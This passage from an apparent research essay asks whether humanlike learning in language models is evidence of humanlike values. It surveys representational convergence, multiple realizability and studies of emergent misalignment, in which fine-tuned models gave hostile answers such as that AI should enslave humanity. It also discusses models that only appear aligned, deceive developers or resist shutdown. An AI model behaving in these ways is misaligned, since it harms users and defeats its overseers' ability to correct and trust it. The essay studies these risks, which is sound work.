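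Some tasks may have only a few procedures that work well, so two learners that both do such a task well have a good chance of sharing one. For instance, any system that matches a verb to a distant subject has to keep track of the subject in the meantime. *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (Lin, 2025) suggests that language models may have found solutions to problems that brains also face.

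Yamins and Nayebi (2026) formalize this idea in *Contravariance Theory*. They consider two networks with similar layers that solve the same hard task using no more units than they need. Suppose a linear map plus a shift, much like the map behind an encoding score, converts one network's activations into the other's at two neighbouring layers. They prove that the individual units must then also match, apart from scale.

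The proof depends on how units respond. In many networks, a unit outputs zero for a negative input and leaves a positive input unchanged, so a graph of its output bends at zero. Suppose a unit in one network receives *x* and its counterpart in the other receives *x* − 1. Before the units respond, subtracting 1 converts the first input into the second. Afterwards, if both outputs are plotted against *x*, one graph bends at *x* = 0 and the other at *x* = 1, and stretching or shifting the outputs cannot line up the bends. The networks can match both before and after this step only if their units bend in the same places.

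Another of their theorems implies that two networks that match at the last layer also match at the earlier layers. Networks that solve the same task already agree in their outputs, so Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between artificial networks and brains is "probably inevitable".

That conclusion goes a good deal further than the theorems, which guarantee a match for at least this share of a layer's units:

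*m* / *d*

Here *m* is the number of units the task requires and *d* is the number the layer has. If a task requires 80 units and the layer has 100, at least 80% of the layer's units match. If the layer has 4,096, the guarantee falls to 2%. Nobody knows *m* for learning English, and both brains and large models probably have plenty of spare capacity. The past tense also seems to have more than one good solution, since both a rule with a list of exceptions and a single network can handle it. Yamins and Nayebi themselves say it is not obvious how strongly correlations between models and brains support the inference.

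Comparisons among AI models give some support to a weaker kind of convergence. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as networks grow they represent the world in increasingly similar ways, even if some learn from images and others from text. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that size alone can inflate the similarity scores. Wider layers can look more alike by chance, and deeper networks offer more pairs of layers from which to report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 such pairs, and two 48-layer networks have 2,304.

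Researchers measured the effect of chance by shuffling the items in one network and recalculating the similarity scores. After they corrected for chance, the trend towards a shared overall structure largely disappeared, but the networks still had similar sets of close neighbours for each item. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction itself can remove the trend when researchers apply it to the best match over many layers. It is therefore still unclear whether the overall structure converges, but the similarity in close neighbours holds up in both analyses.

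### How different procedures can give the same results

Philosophers call the opposing idea multiple realizability. In 1967, Hilary Putnam introduced a version in which the same mental state could exist in physically different systems. On that version, running on silicon doesn't prevent a model from sharing a mechanism with humans. Guest and Martin use the term to mean that systems with different mechanisms can turn the same inputs into the same outputs, which makes a shared mechanism harder to establish.

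Networks can learn the same arithmetic task by different procedures. In modular addition, numbers wrap around as on a clock face, so on a 12-hour clock 9 + 5 = 2. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on this task and found that small changes to the settings or starting weights led to different procedures. Some networks treated the numbers as angles and added them. Others averaged the two positions on the circle and worked out the answer from the midpoint. Some ran several procedures in parallel. Since even a task this simple can be solved in several ways, a matching learning curve for "went" is unlikely to show which procedure produced it.

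A later study, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), found that both kinds of network in this example use the same algorithm at a more abstract level. Each group of units supports a set of evenly spaced answers, such as every fourth number, and combining several groups with different spacings singles out one answer. So whether the networks share a mechanism depends on how abstractly it is described. Anyone claiming that people and models share a mechanism has to specify which steps they mean, because a very general similarity is uninformative. As Guest and Martin observe, brains and networks both perform nonlinear transformations of their inputs, but this explains nothing about how either works.

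Similar activations don't guarantee similar behaviour either, and similar behaviour doesn't guarantee similar activations. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, show this with two-layer linear networks. In the simplest case, a network can multiply its input by 6 using weights of 2 and 3, or of 0.001 and 6,000, with identical outputs but very different activations in between. Braun and colleagues also found that networks that tolerate noise in their weights have much less freedom in how those weights can be set. If the weight of 0.001 drifts up by another 0.001, the output doubles, whereas the same drift in the weight of 2 changes the output by 0.05%. If brains also have to tolerate noise, this could make them more similar to robust networks.

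Large language models may resemble one another more in how they take in a question than in how they answer it. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 16 models on 800 reasoning problems. They divided each model at the first layer where a simple classifier could predict better than chance whether its answer would be right. Similarity, measured by CKA, was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. The size of the drop is doubtful, because CKA again gave untrained networks a higher score than trained ones, and because the later layers prepare answers in different vocabularies. In mathematics, the models were more similar on problems that most of them solved than on problems that most of them failed, while in the other subjects they were at least as similar on the failed problems. Usama and Chang suggest that this is because arithmetic has few correct methods,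 and Yamins and Nayebi's theory would predict greater similarity in that case.

If hard tasks force learners to use the same procedure, the illustrative starting figure should be higher than 20%. If they only force learners to reach the same answers, or to learn in the same order, a match becomes more likely even when the mechanisms differ, so each match is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism.

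Looking inside a system can still help. *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning* (McGrath and Russin, 2024) compares this to learning chess by watching. People can play chess with pieces of any shape, even coconuts, but the identical pieces in the front row are a good clue that they all move in the same way. Careful behavioural tests can also narrow down the possible procedures, according to *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), although it is hard to identify one from behaviour alone.

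### Similar generalization without the same mechanism

A model doesn't need a human mechanism to extend a word or a concept to new cases as people would. Both procedures for clock arithmetic give the right answer to a sum that was missing from the training data, because the task determines the right answer. Similarly, if two language learners both place "spling" near "spring" and extend what they know to nearby words, both may produce "splang" as its past tense, even if they take different steps to get there.

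Researchers can test this kind of agreement directly. Suppose they draw 100 new verbs at random from a large collection, and the model gives the same past tense as most people for all of them. A model that disagreed with most people on 3% of the collection would match them on all 100 verbs only about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰). The researchers can therefore be fairly confident that the true rate of disagreement is below 3%, without knowing anything about the mechanism.

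The result covers only verbs drawn in the same way. Different procedures can agree on every verb in the collection and diverge outside it, so no sample of familiar cases can give a reason to expect agreement on unfamiliar kinds. A shared mechanism would give one, provided the model and humans applied it to similar knowledge.

### A checklist for published claims

1. Would a different mechanism with the same training have produced the pattern less often? The best studies train a rival, or at least a simple baseline such as word counts.
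2. Did the researchers fix the items, the threshold and the definition of a match before looking at the checkpoints?
3. What links the model's output to the human measurement, and does the result survive a different link?
4. Do the model's errors match people's on individual items, especially those where a shortcut gives the wrong answer?
5. If the claim is about development, do the human data come from children of several ages?
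6. How many of the matches are independent? Copies of one architecture trained on the same text count for little more than one.
7. If the model failed to match, would a learner with the human mechanism have matched under the model's conditions?
8. Did anyone change the training or the internal parts, and did the behaviour change as the proposed mechanism predicts?
9. Does the conclusion concern the same answers, the same generalization or the same procedure, and does the evidence reach that far?

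## Whether humanlike development is a reason to trust a model's values

Nobody can test a model in every situation it will meet after release. If a model extended its values to new situations as people do, its developers would have some idea of what to expect, and a childlike learning trajectory can look like evidence that it does. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The model and people acquire a concept, such as honesty, by the same mechanism.
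2. Given similar experience, that mechanism fixes how the concept extends to new cases.
3. Models and people learn and extend values in the same way as other concepts.
4. So the model will extend its values as people do.

A value here is something a person or model treats as worth doing or avoiding. Trusting the model also requires assuming that it acts on the values it has learned and that people extend their own values well.

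### Do models and people judge conduct by the same steps?

There is little evidence for a shared mechanism for verbs, and even less for moral concepts, because researchers studying how models make moral judgments have mostly examined the internals of finished models, and there is no comparable research on children. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga and Yu (2026) studied how 14 models continue sentences such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", where the choice is between "justified" and "wrong". The attention heads that changed this answer affected every kind of normative judgment they tested. These heads accounted for a similar share of the effect on moral answers as on other normative answers; the ratio of the two shares was 1.00 with the cue word in the prompt and 0.90 without it. The models represented which kind of norm was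 involved, but removing that information weakened moral verdicts by only a few percent.

People may also judge morality and etiquette partly by the same steps, so this is not yet a mismatch between models and people. *Value Entanglement* (2026) reports that in some models, the internal measure of how moral a sentence is correlates with the measures of how grammatical it is and of economic value. If a model relies on these measures, spelling mistakes in an account of a kind act could make the act seem less kind. Researchers would have to show people the same sentences to find out whether they make a milder version of this mistake.

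Models' final answers don't suggest that they are converging on human morality either. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) compared many models with a nationally representative sample of people, using a questionnaire about concerns such as loyalty and authority. The models differed from people, and the more capable ones differed more. The larger difference could reflect what developers chose to teach their best models, so it is weak evidence about internal mechanisms. But it is a reason not to assume that a better learner will end up with more typical human values.

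### Knowing a value and acting on it

Models seem to learn a good deal about morality before any developer tries to teach it. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found separate internal directions for five kinds of moral concern in models that had only been pretrained. Post-training strengthened or weakened these directions but did not create them. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) used pretrained models to label moral questions by searching for the most coherent set of answers, with no human labels. Fine-tuning on these labels worked at least as well as fine-tuning on human labels.

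John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis gives a reason to expect this. *Alignment By Default* uses trees as an example. The exact position of each molecule in a tree has no noticeable effect on anything far away, because noise in between wipes out that information. A system that can't track every molecule therefore does best to keep only the information that matters at a distance, which the concept "tree" summarises. Networks of many designs do develop simple internal representations of trees. Wentworth argues that "human" is the same kind of concept, and that people have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns. He gave a 70% chance that networks trained for prediction would end up with a simple representation of human values. He later put at least 85% on the narrower claim that the things people care about are natural abstractions, but was less sure about values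 themselves.

On this view, the concept comes from the structure of the world, so a model could acquire it without developing the way a child does. A childlike trajectory would therefore add little to the case for trusting the model's values.

A model can also know what people value without valuing it, and Wentworth considered getting the model to value it the harder step. Developers train the model on data that is always an imperfect stand-in for what people want. He hoped that training would lead the model to use the concept of human values it already has, because that would be easiest. This requires data good enough to make the concept useful, but too noisy for the model to learn how the data was collected, such as what impresses the people who rate its answers. He gave this a 10 to 20% chance, assuming that the concept is there. Multiplying by the 70% chance that it is there gives 7 to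 14%, in line with his overall estimate of about 10%. He thought the most likely failure was a system that training had shaped to look as if it was doing what people want.

Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, is more hopeful because of the order in which models learn. Natural selection could not make people want to spread their genes as such, because people had no concept of genetic fitness until recently. Models learn what "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean early, so later training can build motives out of those concepts. He grants that a model can know what the words mean without caring about either. A child probably learns in closer to the reverse order, and minds a parent's anger long before understanding the word "honest". If Carlsmith is right, this difference from human development is some reason to trust a model's values.

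### How people come to have values

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, is the best-known defence of the premise that people learn their values. According to *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the research centre where Turner worked, values are influences on decisions that become active in particular contexts. Suppose someone tells a joke and a friend smiles. The smile activates the brain's reward system, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the joke. After many such events, the person has a "shard" that favours spending time with friends, and it can influence plans the person has never tried.

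Pope and Turner also argue that the genome can't wire in a fear of death, because it can't specify in advance where a particular brain will store the concept of death. They conclude that people must learn such values from simpler signals. Genes clearly affect values, since even political attitudes are partly heritable, but they could do so by changing how a person learns.

Even in shard theory, the friend's smile has an effect only because the brain already finds it rewarding. A learner with different rewards would form different shards. So the theory supports the claim that people learn values, but it implies that a model with another source of reward may learn different values.

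Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make a hypothetical brain-like AI safe, argues in *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward* that good values require suitable innate social instincts as well as suitable experience. People have raised wolves and chimpanzees in loving families, and some of these cases ended in serious injuries.

In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (December 2025), Byrnes describes the instinct he considers most important, which he calls Approval Reward. We feel good when another person is paying attention to us and seems pleased, and the feeling extends to cases where we only imagine what that person would think. Byrnes argues that this is why people take pride in following norms when nobody is watching. He doesn't expect ordinary rewards to have that effect. If an engineer secretly pressed a reward button whenever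 a robot followed a rule, the robot would learn to want the engineer to notice it following rules.

This is a theory about the brain, and Byrnes calls his account of the circuit behind it a sketch. It also applies less directly to language models than to the AI he has in mind. He accepts that language models show some of the behaviour that Approval Reward produces, because they learn by imitating people who have it. Researchers disagree about whether imitation will keep producing that behaviour in more powerful models, and Byrnes declines to take a side.

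The dispute also matters for the premise about similar experience. People in different cultures presumably share a learning mechanism, yet as Byrnes notes, they end up with systematically different ideas of a good life. A shared mechanism therefore doesn't guarantee shared values even among humans, and it would be even less likely to produce human values in a model that learned from text, without a body or a childhood.

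### What post-training changes

No stage of childhood closely resembles post-training, which teaches a model how to answer after it has learned to predict text. Children act from the beginning, and other people respond to them.

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed opinions through post-training in Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At each checkpoint, the model answered 550 questions on 11 topics, five times each. Another model, GPT-4o, estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic. The researchers defined drift as

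drift = average probability of a stance at the end − average probability at the start

They also recorded how much of the training a stance needed to come close to its highest or lowest point.

Fine-tuning on example answers had large, early effects. When the smallest Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38 and was close to its peak within 9% of the training steps. When the same model was trained on Alpaca, a set of artificial instructions and answers, that probability rose by only 0.01, while the probability of a supportive answer rose by 0.15. Each time, the model moved towards the most common stance in its training data, since about 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive. Developers use both datasets to teach models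 to follow instructions, not to shape the models' opinions.

Preference training usually had a smaller effect. Bhatia and colleagues call it minimal, which seems too strong, since two of the three methods they tried raised support on climate change by 0.20 and 0.27. They also built a dataset of paired answers that took opposite sides. When the supportive answers were marked as better, one method raised support on immigration by 0.53, while another, which penalises departures from the starting model, left it unchanged. Bhatia and colleagues cite a 2026 report by Josh Engels and others as a successor to this work. It found that fine-tuning on examples also drives the safety properties of Google's Gemini.

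Almost any learner would move towards its examples, so a model that does this resembles a child picking up opinions from the people around them only loosely. Removing every example about immigration and retraining the model would be more informative. A model that had copied individual opinions should then stay roughly where it was before training on that topic, while one that had learned to be neutral in general should still shift. Researchers could give people the same examples and see how far their neutrality spreads to other topics. They would also have to check conduct, because an opinion about immigration doesn't show what a model would do with somebody's visa application.

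### When narrow training changes conduct broadly

Emergent misalignment is a striking case of values spreading beyond the training data. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o to write computer code with security flaws. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, according to Nature Asia's Japanese press summary (2026). It also gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, such as saying that AI should enslave humanity, while the original model gave no such answers.

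The 20% comes from eight questions that the researchers picked because the answers were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. They repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models, comparing each model trained on insecure code with a copy trained on secure code. The effect appeared again in GPT-4o, but only two of the open models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, showed it in both of their runs.

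Schreiber and Goldstein also tested checkpoints within the fine-tuning, which lasted about 40 steps. On average, a model had learned 93% of the coding task at the last checkpoint before its other answers became measurably worse. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping there kept at least 90% of the task. A checkpoint counted as safe if it showed no statistically significant difference from the secure-code copy, so small differences could have escaped notice.

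The timing resembles overregularization, because the model first masters something and then applies it too widely. The runs ended too soon to show whether a model would later have limited the lesson to code, as children eventually limit "-ed" to regular verbs.

#### Competing explanations

On one account, pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, and training on bad code makes it more likely to imitate a malicious one. This would be fairly humanlike, since a person who gets used to cheating at work might cheat elsewhere too. Researchers found support for this account in 2025, when they identified internal directions that seemed to represent such a character. Changing a model's activations along these directions could increase or reduce misalignment.

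Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue against this account. Before fine-tuning, they recorded the model's activations **h** for each test question and the average activations **c** for the training prompts. The distance between them was

distance = 1 − (**h** · **c**) / (‖**h**‖ ‖**c**‖)

which is 0 when the two point in the same direction. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, this distance predicted how harmful the answers would be after training, with an average correlation of −0.73. Questions close to the training data got the worst answers. Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 questions and reported the best layer, both of which can make the relationship look tighter than it is for a single question.

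Rewriting the training examples as code instead of advice, or the reverse, without changing their content cut the rate of misalignment by about half on average. The internal directions didn't carry over well either. Those from models trained on bad medical and bad financial advice were similar (0.77, where 1 is identical), but the medical and insecure-code directions were unrelated (−0.04). When Li and colleagues told models to play an evil character, distance made no difference to the answers. They take this to show that fine-tuning doesn't simply switch on such a character, although a learned character might behave differently from one the model is told to play.

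Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that the model's earlier state matters. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, they predicted scores after fine-tuning from activations recorded before it. They found no training schedule that fitted the task equally well and left the model clearly better aligned. Early stopping may still reduce misalignment, because a model can perform a task nearly as well while fitting its training data less closely.

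The effect may also be less stable than it first appeared. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once. After the researchers evened out a superficial property of the data, models repeatedly became misaligned and recovered. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) calls the cause of misalignment's broad spread "contested" and recommends comparing each harmful dataset with a matched harmless one.

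#### Does it resemble human generalization?

Li and colleagues' distance effect can't answer this, because people also tend to carry a lesson over to similar cases first. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, made a more direct comparison. They trained three models to show more of one trait at a time, from a list of 24 that included cooperation, spitefulness and power-seeking, and measured how every other trait changed. They then tried several ways of predicting those changes:

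| Basis for the prediction | Correlation with the changes after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on other models | 0.71 |
| Telling the same model to show the trait | 0.58 |
| Open-ended guesses by Claude Opus 5.5 | about 0.35 |
| Correlations between traits in people | 0.32 |
| The effect of training the second trait on the first | 0.18 |

Hunter and colleagues say the human correlations capture roughly half of the predictable signal, because they are about 0.32, while different models correlate with one another at about 0.69. Measured by shared variance, the fraction is closer to a fifth (0.32² / 0.69²). The human figures also came from Claude's knowledge of the psychology literature, and they predicted no better than Claude's open-ended guesses.

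Some of the mismatches are large. Training models to cooperate made them less agreeable and less caring towards users, and more willing to comply with harmful requests, which is the opposite of what human psychology would lead us to expect. But the human figures describe differences between people, while the experiment changed one trait in one model. Cooperative people may tend to be agreeable even if teaching someone to cooperate doesn't make them more agreeable. A fair test would train volunteers on a narrow and harmless habit, such as bluffing in a game, then ask them and the models the same questions about honesty in other situations.

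The second row of the table is also relevant to the dispute about characters. If fine-tuning a model on a trait has effects fairly similar to asking it for that trait, the two methods have more in common than Li and colleagues' result suggests.

### An illustration: honesty and the surprise party

Suppose a model has learned the rule "do not deceive". Ana is planning a surprise party for Tom, and when he asks about Saturday, she tells him she has no plans. Most people would accept this. A model that overregularized honesty would condemn Ana, much as a child who has learned to form the past tense with "-ed" says "goed".

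No one appears to have run this test, and all the numbers below are invented. A researcher could end each story with "What Ana did was" and calculate

*p*(fine) / (*p*(fine) + *p*(wrong))

at every checkpoint. An overregularizing model might give these results:

| Story | Late in pretraining | Early in post-training | End of post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana hides Tom's surprise party | 80% | 30% | 85% |
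| Ana hides that she sold Tom's bicycle | 35% | 5% | 5% |
| Ana tells Tom the truth about Saturday | 90% | 90% | 95% |
| Ana hides Tom's shoes and denies it, as everyone does on an invented holiday | 50% | 20% | 80% |

The party story gives the U-shaped curve. The truthful story checks whether the model has started to call everything wrong, which would produce the same dip. The invented holiday serves the same purpose as "rick" in Berko's study, because the model can't have memorised the answer. If accuracy recovers on the party story but not on the invented holiday, the model has probably learned a list of exceptions rather than what makes them acceptable.

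The early 80% may reflect only the phrase "surprise party", which mostly appears in cheerful sentences. A version in which Tom has begged his friends never to throw him a surprise party would test this. A model that understands the exception should approve of Ana much less, while one that reacts to the phrase would hardly change its answer.

The opposite error would be to extend the exception to ordinary deceit, such as by judging it "fine" to hide the sale of the bicycle because the truth would upset Tom. This corresponds to saying "pang" for "pinged". Researchers should count this error separately because it is much more worrying than the first for anyone relying on the model.

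Post-training checkpoints should be close together at the start, because the opinions in *Value Drifts* changed very early. The researcher should also present the same stories to adults and to children of several ages.

Even a close match would not show which mechanism produced it. The learner with two weights would produce the dip if ordinary lies replaced regular verbs and the party replaced "go". Retraining with more stories about ordinary lies, but the same number about parties, would help separate the explanations, because a deeper dip would suggest that the same weights handle both kinds of story.

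These tests measure only the model's judgments, so a further test has to let it act. Suppose the model manages Ana's calendar and Tom asks it what she is doing on Saturday. It could lie, tell him about the party, or tell him to ask Ana. A model might call Ana's secret "fine" and still reveal it. Adults would probably disagree about whether an assistant should lie for her.

### Why a match or a mismatch doesn't settle whether a model is safe

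A model that reveals a surprise party rather than lie about it applies honesty differently from most people, but it is hardly dangerous. A developer might even prefer it to a model that tells white lies as readily as people do. Carlsmith makes the general point with image classifiers, which can be reliable enough to use, even on pictures unlike their training data, despite making some mistakes that no person would make. In his view, safety depends most on a model refusing to do things like deceive its developers or resist being shut down. Strange motives could produce that refusal as well as familiar ones.

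Carlsmith accepts that people will find it harder to predict how unfamiliar motives apply in a new case, and he regards relying on such motives in systems smarter than people as extremely dangerous. If a model's development doesn't match a human's, that is therefore a reason to test the model more widely and rely less on intuitions about what a person would do.

A match with humans is reassuring only as far as people behave well. People lose sympathy for those they regard as enemies, and some take pleasure in their suffering. Byrnes would leave that pleasure out of an AI. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he also worries about motives that most people would call good. When he is tempted to say something dishonest, he imagines being caught and feeling ashamed. A far more capable system with the same motive might find lies that nobody could detect, and then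 the thought of being caught would no longer deter it.

Byrnes doesn't treat this as settled. People also take pride in honesty for its own sake, and some care how they would look to a fictional hero who can never catch them. Researchers could look for the difference by varying whether Tom could ever find out about the bicycle in the surprise-party stories. If people and a model both became more tolerant of the lie when discovery was impossible, their similarity would be a reason to be wary of the model's values.
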